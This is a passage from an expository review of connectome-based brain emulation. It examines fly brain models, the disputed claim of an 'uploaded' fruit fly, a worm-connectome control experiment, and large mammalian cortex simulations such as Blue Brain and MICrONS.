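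At that share, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 parameter settings (0.8 per cent), while the two shuffled versions did so in 34 and 28 per cent. Real flies learn with the real wiring, so the model is probably missing something. Liu does not conclude that the fly would be better off with shuffled connections.

Liu also tested Lappalainen and colleagues' trained visual model with a connectome rotated by 180 degrees. With suitable settings, the rotated network can perform almost as well as the original. Reusing the original's settings, however, raised its error by 32 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for a network whose connections Liu had spatially scrambled.

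These findings weaken some of the fly results more than others. Shiu and colleagues fitted the strength per synapse to the real wiring and then applied it to the shuffled versions, as in P1, so their result of 1 in 100 probably overstates the importance of the wiring. Minnick and colleagues did much the same and scaled their steering rule to the real network's activity. But this criticism doesn't affect the predictions that Shiu and colleagues confirmed in living flies, because those tests compare the model with an animal.

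### Rhythm and coordination in walking

A study of walking avoids much of this problem by tuning every network separately. Earlier simulations had found a circuit of three neurons in the nerve cord that generates a walking rhythm when a descending neuron from the brain activates it. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in the published simulator that a circuit of 148 neurons, including these three, can produce the rhythm, and that it fails if any of the three is missing. This shows what the rhythm requires in the simulator, which may differ from what it requires in a fly.

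A rhythm is easy to produce in a simulated network. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of two connectomes, each with more than 10,000 neurons, and compared them with several kinds of rewired network. They trained no connections and chose three overall settings separately for each network. Many rewired networks were more rhythmic than the real ones.

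The real wiring produced better coordination than the rewired networks did. Walking requires the muscles that extend a joint to alternate with those that flex it. Guan and colleagues scored this from −1, when the opposing muscles' motor neurons are active together, to 1, when they alternate perfectly. The two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their rewired versions scored at most 0.15 and 0.08. When the team swapped inputs between the motor neurons for opposing muscles, the alternation disappeared, even though the strength of the input to each neuron barely changed. The real networks' scores are still low, and most of the coordination is at the joint between the leg and the body.

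### Why flies may suit this approach

The fly and worm results differ partly because the tests differed. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly thousands of pairs of worm neurons affect one another, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a fly neuron matters for one behaviour. Shiu and colleagues warn that their model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so it might well fail a test like the one used for the worm.

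Biology probably contributes too, because many of the fly's actions seem to depend on short, strong pathways. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, while the brain's cognitive regions have weaker and more widespread effects. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that modelled activity in the fly brain divides among small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another, although this too is a prediction from the wiring. In such pathways, an error in one neuron's gain has little chance to grow. By contrast, the model's worst failure, in the antennal lobe, involved a loop of neurons that kept exciting each other.

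Spikes may also make it easier to predict a fly's behaviour from its wiring. A neuron that fires only above a threshold is unaffected by many small errors in its input, because it stays silent with or without them. Most of the worm's neurons send graded signals, which pass such errors on. Many neurons in the fly's early visual system also send graded signals, and Lappalainen and colleagues had to train their model of that system before it could predict responses to motion.

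The fly's visual system also contains many copies of each cell type, so a few hundred numbers can describe tens of thousands of neurons. Its connections are sparse, which leaves fewer ways to perform a task. Lappalainen and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity with artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. A model given only a network's wiring and task reproduced the activity of the original neurons with a median correlation of 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when four-fifths did.

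Finally, fly researchers can use genetic tools to activate one cell type at a time in a living animal, so they can check a model's predictions quickly. Mammals offer fewer of these advantages. Detailed maps of mammalian visual cortex still cover only what *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* calls "tiny slivers of visual systems", and no mammalian connectome yet covers the whole path from a sense organ through the brain to a muscle.

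## Does lifelike behaviour in a virtual body show that a brain has been copied?

Lifelike behaviour in a virtual body is weak evidence that a brain has been copied, because the body model, or the software that links it to the brain model, can produce most of the behaviour. Two projects from March 2026 show this, one unintentionally and the other deliberately.

On 8 March, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* on X, with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and gave its "behavior accuracy" as 91 per cent, without explaining what that measured. A 2024 brain model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues also got 91 per cent of its testable predictions right. If the figure comes from that work, it measures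 the accuracy of the earlier model's predictions about particular neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a living one.

### How Eon's virtual fly works

Two days later the company published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined three existing models: Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' trained visual model, and NeuroMechFly, the simulated body that Minnick and colleagues also used. The body has 87 joints and is modelled on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain model calculates a response to what the fly senses, the body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

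| Event in the virtual world | Neurons it activates | Neurons Eon reads | Effect on the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste of food | Taste neurons | DNa01 and DNa02 | Steering |
| | | oDN1 | Forward speed |
| | | MN9 | Feeding |
| Dust on the antennae | Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae | Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
| Images | Neurons of the visual system | None specifically | No substantial effect yet |

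Apart from MN9, the neurons that Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In a living fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn these signals into leg movements. Eon's model has no nerve cord, so the descending neurons adjust controllers, which are programs that already produce particular movements. For walking, the team slightly modified NeuroMechFly's controllers, which had been trained to imitate real flies. The brain model therefore influences how fast the fly walks and which way it turns, while the controller determines how the six legs move. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

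The team acknowledges the model's limits. They chose by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the sensory neurons and how strongly each descending neuron affects the body, and they call such choices somewhat arbitrary. They read the activity of only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. They call the visual system's activity "decorative", and they have not yet connected the brain's escape signals to the body. Hunger, arousal and recent experience, which all change how a living fly responds, are largely missing. They also warn against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

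A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when touching food and otherwise walk towards the taste could produce much the same video. Eon's account doesn't compare the brain model with such a script. The model may still be doing something fly-like, since Shiu and colleagues had already shown that it links sugar to MN9 and antennal touch to grooming neurons. But they showed this before the model was given a body, and adding the body doesn't strengthen their evidence.

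### The dispute over the word "upload"

In Robert Hart's article for The Verge, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), several researchers objected to the claim. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that Eon should have compared the virtual fly with data from real flies, using clearly defined measures. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a report detailed enough for other scientists to reproduce the work.

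Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the group was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because its model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. He overstates this a little, since the model uses predicted transmitters to decide which neurons excite and which inhibit. But the connection strengths are only synapse counts multiplied by a constant, and Nayebi is right that the motor system isn't a copy either.

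The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, made a more general objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body model that can already balance and walk will hide a brain model's mistakes, because even a noisy or badly timed signal produces a proper step. The foundation also suspects that the task was too easy. If the fly meets dust, then a taste trail, then food, it may have only one sensible action at each moment, so the video can't show whether the brain model would choose well between alternatives.

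Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, was among the critics. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had privately advised the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence.

Andregg stood by the claim but conceded to The Verge that the model "isn't a perfect replica of a fly" and said that uploading comes in different levels. Shiu was more cautious, agreeing in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model was not a full copy and saying he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

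Emulation can reasonably be seen as a matter of degree. By that standard, Shiu and colleagues' model was already a partial emulation in 2024, and connecting it to a body that could walk by itself did not make it more faithful.

### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*. The paper describes a deliberately absurd model that uses the connectome of *C. elegans* to make a simulated fly walk.

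The worm part had all 302 neurons, which used graded signals instead of spikes. Unlike in BAAIWorm, the strength of each connection was based only on its number of synapses, and its sign on the sending neuron's transmitter. The team did not train any of these values. The fly's body had 148 sensor readings for the angles of its legs and body and how fast these were changing. The team fed random mixtures of these readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, smell or something else.

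The only part that learned was a decoder, an artificial neural network that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a reward, in this case for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs.

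It isn't hard to see how a decoder could do this. Suppose the legs are already stepping with a steady rhythm, and two worm neurons pick up that rhythm a quarter of a cycle apart, as sin(ωt) and cos(ωt). By adding the two signals in different proportions, the decoder can make a rhythm with any strength A and any timing φ:

a · sin(ωt) + b · cos(ωt) = A · sin(ωt + φ)

With a = 1 and b = 0, a leg follows the first neuron. With a = −1 and b = 0 it moves half a cycle later, and with a = 0 and b = −1 a quarter of a cycle later. The decoder can therefore coordinate six legs by learning a and b for each leg. The real decoder is much more flexible, since it is non-linear and receives signals from many motor neurons.

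This example doesn't depend on the worm, because any network that passes on the rhythm with a variety of delays would work. The body's sensors may already be enough, since the speed of a swinging joint peaks a quarter of a cycle before its angle does. Brunton and colleagues similarly explain that the worm neurons were active in cycles because the stepping legs drove them, and say that a randomly connected network could have worked equally well. Reservoir computing uses the same idea. Engineers leave a random network unchanged and train only the part that reads its activity.

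*The digital sphinx* didn't test a random network. Reviewers for the journal eLife, whose comments accompany the paper, asked for versions with random or shuffled connections. One reviewer pointed out that a worm also moves rhythmically, so the decoder might have found something biologically meaningful in the worm's circuits. Another suspected that behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, would be harder to produce this way. A simpler control would connect the fly's sensors directly to the decoder, without the worm's network in between.

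Other work makes the claim about random networks plausible, at least for rhythms. Guan and colleagues found that many rewired fly networks were more rhythmic than the real ones. They also cite a study of trained networks in which the apparent advantages of a connectome largely disappeared when each neuron in the comparison networks had the same number of connections as in the connectome.

The virtual body walked like a fly even with a worm's connectome, so realistic walking cannot establish that the brain model is accurate. This conclusion holds regardless of how a random network would perform.

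How far this applies to Eon depends on how its model connects the brain to the body. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning to connect the model's parts, but Eon's own account says the team set the links between brain and body by hand. Links set by hand can't learn to compensate for a wrong brain, as the sphinx's decoder can. Eon's walking controller still does much to compensate for one, because it was trained on real flies before the brain model was added. Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

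The warning applies more directly to work by Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, they used an adult fly's connectome as a controller and trained it by deep reinforcement learning to move a simulated body. The controller needed less practice to learn than the other networks they tried. That is some evidence that the fly's wiring is a useful starting point for learning to move, but the trained controller may work quite differently from a fly's brain.

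### Models with fixed links

The digital sphinx is a weaker objection to studies in which researchers fix the links between brain and body in advance and then change only the wiring. In Minnick and colleagues' untrained model, the real and rewired networks received the same input and drove the body by the same rules, yet the flies with rewired networks found far fewer odour sources. The difference must come from the wiring, because no decoder could learn to compensate for bad wiring.

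It is less clear which features of the wiring matter. In a recorded run, 77 per cent of the neurons in the real network's mushroom body were active, compared with 2 per cent in the rewired one. Across all runs, the mushroom body produced 154 spikes per 50-millisecond step in the real network and 7.5 in the rewired one. The rewired flies may have failed mainly because too little activity reached this region, a problem that many other wirings might have avoided. A stricter control would adjust each rewired network until its mushroom body was about as active as the real network's.

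As in Eon's model, the body model generated the gait, and the leg motor neurons only set its strength. The comparison is therefore evidence about the wiring that carries an odour signal to the mushroom body's output, but not about the wiring that coordinates the legs.

Guan and colleagues tested leg coordination without a body or a trained decoder. They activated two descending neurons and read the result from motor neurons grouped by muscle. The real wiring did better than the rewired networks, and their comparison suggests why. Most of the influence on a pair of opposing muscles came from neurons that affect both. In the two real networks, 88 and 83 per cent of this shared influence excited one muscle while inhibiting the other, compared with 16 to 49 per cent in the rewired networks. The result depends partly on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team treated it as excitatory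 in earlier, shorter simulations, the real network lost its advantage over the rewired networks that kept the most developmental structure.

### Tests that could expose a false copy

One eLife reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome and hadn't known this from the start. They could not have discovered it just by watching the model walk. Finding food can be an equally easy test to pass. When Minnick and colleagues removed a random fifth of the neurons from their model, the virtual fly still reached an average of 2.5 of 3 food sources.

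Carboncopies Foundation argues that tests of an emulation should measure how closely its internal activity matches the animal's, rather than how well it performs a task. By comparing identified neurons in the model and the living animal, researchers can detect a model that behaves correctly but has the wrong neural activity. Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies, for instance, navigated well even though far too many of their Kenyon cells responded to odours. The foundation also suggests checking the fly's internal compass and comparing activity when the fly isn't performing a task. The sphinx would fail these tests because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

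Models with different parameters can produce the same activity, so matching a brain's activity doesn't show that a model has copied the brain. Perturbations can distinguish between such models, provided that nobody used the results to build them. Silencing oDN1 in Eon's fly would be a poor test, since the team made that neuron control the fly's speed. Silencing a neuron several synapses earlier would be more informative.

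Minnick and colleagues ran a version of this test by switching off their steering rules and activating descending neurons in the virtual fly. Activating DNa01 turned the fly towards the stimulated side, as it does in living flies. But activating DNa02 on both sides made the virtual fly speed up, whereas living flies slow down. DNp09, which can make living flies walk forwards, slowed the virtual fly, and the giant fibre, an escape neuron, had no effect. The model's success at finding food had not revealed these errors.

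Testing a model in a new situation can reveal that it has only learned one task. In September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that one fly, which played a rhythm game, was overtrained on a single music track and could not play others. According to its creator, it hardly used what it saw. Researchers could test Eon's fly by giving it a choice between food and grooming, or by offering it sugar just after a large meal. A living fly's response to sugar depends on how hungry it is, but Eon's model does not include hunger.

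Comparing a model with rewired versions of its network shows whether the body or decoder would produce the same behaviour with almost any network. If the model has a trained decoder, researchers should train a new one for each rewired network. Otherwise the real wiring has the same kind of unfair advantage that Liu found. A model that beats every rewired version may still have the wrong activity or respond wrongly to perturbations, so this test can't replace the others.

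A test of learning checks whether a model changes with experience as the animal does. Eon's fly would fail because, as Andregg acknowledges, it cannot form long-term memories. The test also needs its own control, such as punishment without an odour, which exposed the flaw in Minnick and colleagues' uncorrected network.

The Carboncopies Foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of an individual animal. In Kaufman's test for worms, researchers train two groups in opposite ways before scanning them. They could adapt the test to flies, but mapping even two fly brains would be expensive.

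## What have simulations of mammalian cortex shown?

Simulations of mammalian cortex show that researchers can build a circuit from incomplete data and get broadly realistic activity, usually after some tuning. They are much weaker evidence on whether a measured connectome is enough for emulation, because almost none contains one. The cortex is the layered sheet of tissue on the surface of the brain that supports much of perception, planning and memory. Some modellers reconstruct a small piece of it from statistics about its neurons and connections, while others simulate as many neurons as a supercomputer can hold. More recently, a large collaboration has recorded neural activity and mapped connections in the same piece of cortex.

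### How Blue Brain built a circuit without a connectome

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, in partnership with IBM. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's best-known model, which represents a piece of the cortex that processes touch on the hind leg in a two-week-old rat. The piece measures 0.29 cubic millimetres and has about 31,000 neurons, whose connections nobody had mapped.

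The team first recorded more than 14,000 neurons with patch-clamp electrodes in slices of living tissue and stained each one. The stain showed the shape of 2,052 cells well enough to classify them, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. They distinguished 55 types by shape, using these cells and published reports. They then divided these into 207 types by electrical behaviour, such as whether a cell fires steadily or in bursts. They had no tracing for a few rare types, so they used the shape of the same kind of cell from a neighbouring layer.

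The team had only a thousand tracings for a circuit of 31,000 neurons, so they made copies with small random variations. They placed the copies in a virtual block of tissue at the densities they had measured for each layer.

They then inferred the wiring from the cells' shapes. A program found the places where one neuron's axon came close to another's dendrite and treated them as possible synapses. It kept only as many as were consistent with the measured density of boutons (the small swellings on an axon where synapses form) and the measured number of synapses that usually join a connected pair. Suppose an axon has 200 boutons and passes within reach of 1,000 dendrites. It can form only about 200 synapses, so the program has to discard about 800 of the possible ones.

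The finished circuit had about 37 million synapses in 8 million connections, or roughly 1,200 synapses per neuron. About one in 120 of the possible pairs of neurons were connected, but the statistics don't determine which ones. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* analyses seven versions of the circuit, each with a different set of connections. None of them is a map of a particular rat's cortex.

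Finally, the team gave each type of neuron and synapse an electrical model and added input fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex.

Markram and colleagues report that the simulation reproduced a range of experiments in slices and in living animals "without parameter tuning". That claim applies to the network as a whole, since the team had already built the models of single neurons and synapses to match recordings. The most prominent result is that the simulated neurons fired together under some physiological conditions and largely independently under others, with a sharp transition between the two. These conditions include the concentration of calcium around the cells.

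This result is impressive for a model made from such patchy data. But much simpler random networks also switch between synchronous and asynchronous firing, so it is weak evidence that the model's 8 million connections are correct.

### Later reconstructions and the Human Brain Project

According to *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, neurons in the Blue Brain circuit also lacked most of their synapses, because those come from regions outside the model. Later versions replace the missing input with randomly fluctuating input to every cell body. An algorithm sets the average and variability of this replacement input so that neurons fire at realistically low rates and respond realistically to a brief whisker touch.

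The largest of these versions has more than a hundred times as many neurons as the 2015 circuit. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and Pokorny (2026) describe a model of eight regions of the rat's touch cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduced the timing of stimulus responses to within milliseconds.

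This model's successes are somewhat weaker evidence because the team calibrated its activity. They recreated five laboratory experiments but had used two of them for calibration, so only three are independent tests. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers also filled gaps by using mouse data for rats, adult data for juveniles, and data from two well-studied regions for the whole area.

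In a 2009 lecture, Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. This goal helped launch the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the programme's scientific direction and management, and its leadership changed the following year. The programme then put more effort into brain atlases, shared data and software. It ended without producing a simulated human brain, but these resources are still available through a research service called EBRAINS.

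The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, chose a smaller target, the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1), for which it could collect much of the data itself. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its 2020 model as a column 400 micrometres in radius with about 52,000 detailed neurons. The modellers surrounded the column with 179,000 point neurons to keep its edges from distorting its activity. Another part of the model turned films into spikes from the thalamus, so researchers could give the model the same images as a mouse.

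The wiring again came from statistics. The team took connection probabilities and synaptic strengths from a survey of published experiments, according to a NEST Conference abstract, *Bio-realistic models of cortical circuits as a freely shared platform for discovery* (2022). In May 2026 the Allen Institute still used this column as its example of how far models of the mouse brain had come.

### The "cat brain" and other very large simulations

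Markram's partnership with IBM soured when another IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, started a competing project. Modha announced a simulation of a mouse brain in 2007 and a simulation of a cat brain in 2009, which had more than a billion neurons. Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, called the cat simulation "a scam", and sent copies to reporters.

Markram's scientific objection was that Modha's neurons were too simple. They were simpler than Blue Brain's, each of which has hundreds of electrical compartments. But in the book excerpt published by Scientific American, Sebastian Seung argues that the attack also cast doubt on Markram's own work. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and Blue Brain had no well-defined criterion for success either. It also lacked a connectome to show how to join its realistic neurons.

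Later simulations have used better biological data. In 2025 an international team simulated the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* reports that the model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The team used the Allen Institute's data about cells and connections. The model can't be a copy of one mouse's wiring, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses.

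*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) cites a human-scale simulation of the cerebellum, the region that contains most of the brain's neurons, on K, an earlier Japanese supercomputer. Bossard and colleagues describe models of one hemisphere of the human cortex with millions of neurons and billions of synapses. A real hemisphere has several billion cortical neurons, so these models include only a small fraction of that number. Their long-range connections come from diffusion imaging, a brain scan that shows bundles of fibres but not individual synapses.

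Most of these models run slowly. The hemisphere model needs about 200 core-hours on a machine with 768 cores to produce 10 seconds of activity. If all the cores work at once, that takes about 16 minutes, or 94 times as long as the activity. A much more detailed model of rat touch cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to produce ten minutes of activity, which is more than 860 times the length of the activity.

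A simulation's size and speed are not evidence that it matches a real brain, because a program will run whatever wiring and constants its builders give it. If a model neuron has the wrong gain, ten million copies of it will all have the wrong gain. Large models are useful for some questions, such as how activity spreads between regions. But researchers must judge them by comparing their activity with an animal's, and they can do that with small models as well. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions of their fly model with experiments, and that model has only about one-eightieth as many neurons as the Fugaku model.

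Bossard and colleagues add that the right comparison depends on what a model is for. A model can miss every individual spike and still give the right average activity across a population, which may be enough for a study of anaesthesia but would not be enough for an emulation.

### Recording and mapping the same cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request in neuroscience. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes how the MICrONS project came fairly close to achieving this in a single mouse.

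They first recorded the living animal in 14 sessions over about a week. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head fixed and watched a screen for about 84 minutes per session. The screen mostly showed ten-second clips from films, sports videos and virtual environments, and showed artificial patterns the rest of the time. Calcium imaging captured the responses of about 75,900 neurons in V1 and three neighbouring visual areas.

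The team then removed the tissue and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices over 12 days, working in shifts around the clock so that someone could stop the machine if it began to lose slices. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices. Software reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, and people matched many of the recorded neurons to their reconstructions.

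This is the kind of aligned dataset that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, but it has large gaps. Only excitatory neurons carried the calcium indicator, so the recordings leave out the inhibitory cells that help control those neurons. People have proofread only some of the neurons, and many axons enter or leave the block.

### Predicting responses without the wiring

Researchers can predict the activity of these neurons fairly well without using the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial neural network on recordings alone. It receives the film the mouse is watching and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. A shared core turns these inputs into visual features. The network assigns each neuron a location in the visual field and 512 weights, which determine how strongly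 the neuron responds to each feature there.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For a new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the remaining parts, which required much less data.

They scored the model by correlating its predictions with the recorded responses, then dividing by the highest correlation any model could reach, since real neurons respond a little differently each time. On films it had not seen, the model scored between 0.58 and 0.76 across the MICrONS sessions. Models trained from scratch on one session scored 0.48 to 0.65. Squaring the first set of scores suggests that the model captures between a third and three-fifths of the predictable variation in the responses.

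The team trained the model only on natural films, but it could also predict responses to new kinds of image, such as drifting stripes. With 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on this test, whereas models trained from scratch needed more than an hour of recordings to do the same. For neurons with a strong preference for lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of that angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured one.

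By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, this model is a simulation, not an emulation. Its neurons don't affect one another, because each reads from the shared core, so researchers can't silence one and watch what happens to its partners. The recordings also cover only head-fixed mice watching a screen. The model is still useful for emulation research, because researchers can go on testing a neuron's responses after they have destroyed the tissue to map it.

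Well-funded groups including Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building similar models in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The article also reports a debate between Bing Brunton, of the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity will help to explain it. Good predictions of responses to images would not settle that question, because they don't show that a model can predict the effects of stimulating neurons.

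### Do connected neurons respond alike?

The MICrONS map can be used to test Peters' rule, the assumption behind Blue Brain's wiring. The rule holds that synapses form more or less at random where axons and dendrites happen to meet. Seung predicted in his book that researchers would find many exceptions to the rule once they had connectomes.

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) started from 148 recorded neurons with hand-proofread axons. For each axon, they compared the neurons it connects to with "near misses", whose dendrites come within 5 micrometres of the axon but receive no synapse from it, and with neurons in the same region that never come that close. They measured how similarly two neurons respond to films, mostly using responses predicted by Wang and colleagues' model, and got the same overall result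 with the original recordings.

An axon's targets responded more like the sending neuron than the near misses did, and the near misses responded more like it than neurons farther from the axon did. This pattern, known as like-to-like wiring, held within V1, within the neighbouring areas, and for connections between them in both directions. Peters' rule alone would not predict the difference between targets and near misses.

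Axons tended to run near the dendrites of neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field and prefer similar features. But among neurons close enough to connect, only similar feature preferences made a synapse more likely. Given the right cell shapes, a program that infers wiring from them can capture some of the effect on which neurons run close together, but not the effect on which of those neurons connect.

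The effect is real but small. Across 6,608 connected pairs, neurons with more similar responses had larger synapses, but the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in synapse size. Knowing how two neurons respond therefore helps little in predicting the strength of their connection. Ding and colleagues think that their measurements somewhat understate like-to-like wiring, because some axons were not fully traced and some connected pairs were therefore counted as near misses.

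Predicting responses from wiring is even harder with these data. The 6,608 pairs give fewer than two known inputs per receiving neuron, whereas a common type of cell in layer 5 of the cortex typically has about 2,550 inputs. Researchers know too few of a neuron's inputs to work out its response by adding them up.

Responses do predict some other aspects of anatomy. Wang and colleagues used only the 512 weights that describe each neuron's responses to predict its visual area and cell type. They identified the correct area, out of four, 68 per cent of the time (25 per cent by chance) and the correct cell type, out of 11, 32 per cent of the time (9 per cent by chance). Neurons also differ in which changes to an image leave their responses the same, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* finds that connections in the upper layers of V1 reflect these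 differences.

These results don't show whether two neurons respond alike because one drives the other, or whether they connected because they were already active together. Ding and colleagues favour an explanation based on plasticity that strengthens connections between neurons that fire together. They also trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, and it developed like-to-like connections without being explicitly trained to. Removing those connections reduced its accuracy more than removing random connections of the same strength. This suggests that the pattern is useful, but an artificial network can't show how a mouse acquires it.

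### A simulation built from the new map

The closest counterpart in cortex to the worm and fly experiments is a new model of V1 from the Allen Institute. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built ten versions of the model, each with about 67,000 point neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. They used MICrONS and a second electron-microscope dataset to estimate how likely each pair of types is to connect, how this changes with distance, and how many inputs each neuron receives. They then drew connections at random from these statistics, with a like-to-like rule built in, and took synaptic strengths from patch-clamp recordings of connected pairs of neurons.

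The untrained network was stable but did not behave much like a mouse's cortex, so the team trained it to match recordings from living mice. Each training step used half a second of moving stripes and half a second of grey screen. Training changed the strength of the connections within V1 and of the background input, but not which neurons were connected. The table gives the median similarity between the model and the recordings. Higher numbers mean a closer match.

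| Activity compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates without a stimulus | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Firing rates in response to moving stripes | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Selectivity for the angle of the stripes | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Firing rates in response to natural images | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Selectivity for particular natural images | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The improvement on natural images is the best evidence for the model, because the team had not used such images in training. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the trained network runs faster than real time. The institute's 2020 model had needed tuning by hand, which was extremely slow.

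These scores compare the range of activity in each cell type with the range in living mice, so the model can score well even if none of its neurons matches a real one. Wang and colleagues' model has no wiring, but it predicts the responses of individual neurons.

Ito and colleagues did find an effect of wiring. In their model, the near-projecting cells of layer 5 responded to images less reliably than the layer's other excitatory cells, even though all of them had the same training targets. The team found the same difference in the MICrONS recordings from the living mouse. It may arise because near-projecting cells have fewer inputs in the wiring map, typically about 680, compared with about 2,550 and 7,400 for the other two types of excitatory cell in layer 5, and because relatively few of their inputs come from the layers that carry visual signals forward.

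They also found that the right activity doesn't guarantee the right connections. When they removed the constraint that kept synaptic strengths within realistic ranges, the trained network could still match the recorded activity, but its connection patterns changed. Prinz and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the lobster circuit.

Other groups also use the MICrONS data. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) uses the proofread neurons to study how wiring affects the timescales of neural activity, and *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the data to shape artificial recurrent networks. A conference poster, *A computational pipeline for simulating mouse visual cortex microcircuits* (2025), comes closer to simulating the mapped circuit. The researchers corrected unproofread connections using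 templates from proofread ones and ran the result as a spiking network, so the simulated wiring is partly measured and partly inferred.

### Did the large projects fail?

Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project tested whether sparse measurements and general rules can replace a connectome. Their builders had no connectome to test, so the projects are poor evidence against structural sufficiency, though people sometimes cite them as proof that brain emulation doesn't work. They did fail to deliver on Markram's promise of a human brain within ten years.

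The results on that question are mixed. Such a circuit can reproduce the overall activity of a piece of cortex, at least after calibration, and the later Blue Brain model matched some experiments that its builders had not used to calibrate it. But Ding and colleagues found that real synapses depend on more than the shapes and positions of cells. Nobody knows how much this affects the circuit's behaviour, because the effect is weak for any single pair of cells but present throughout the tissue.

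MICrONS makes a more direct test possible, but much of the synaptic input to neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex comes from outside the map, whereas a map of a whole worm or fly brain shows where nearly all of a neuron's input comes from. Modellers of cortex have to invent the outside input or take it from recordings. If the simulation then goes wrong, the cause may be the invented input rather than the wiring.

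In another respect, cortex may be easier to simulate than the worm, which has only two or three neurons of each type. Seung argues that describing how all the worm's types work could therefore take more information than its connectome contains. Human brains have far fewer types than neurons, so once researchers have modelled each type, almost all the differences between brains might lie in the wiring. The ratios of neurons to types in rodent simulations are encouraging. Blue Brain had about 150 neurons for each of its 207 types, and Ito and colleagues represented 67,000 neurons with 201 neuron models, or about 330 neurons for each model.

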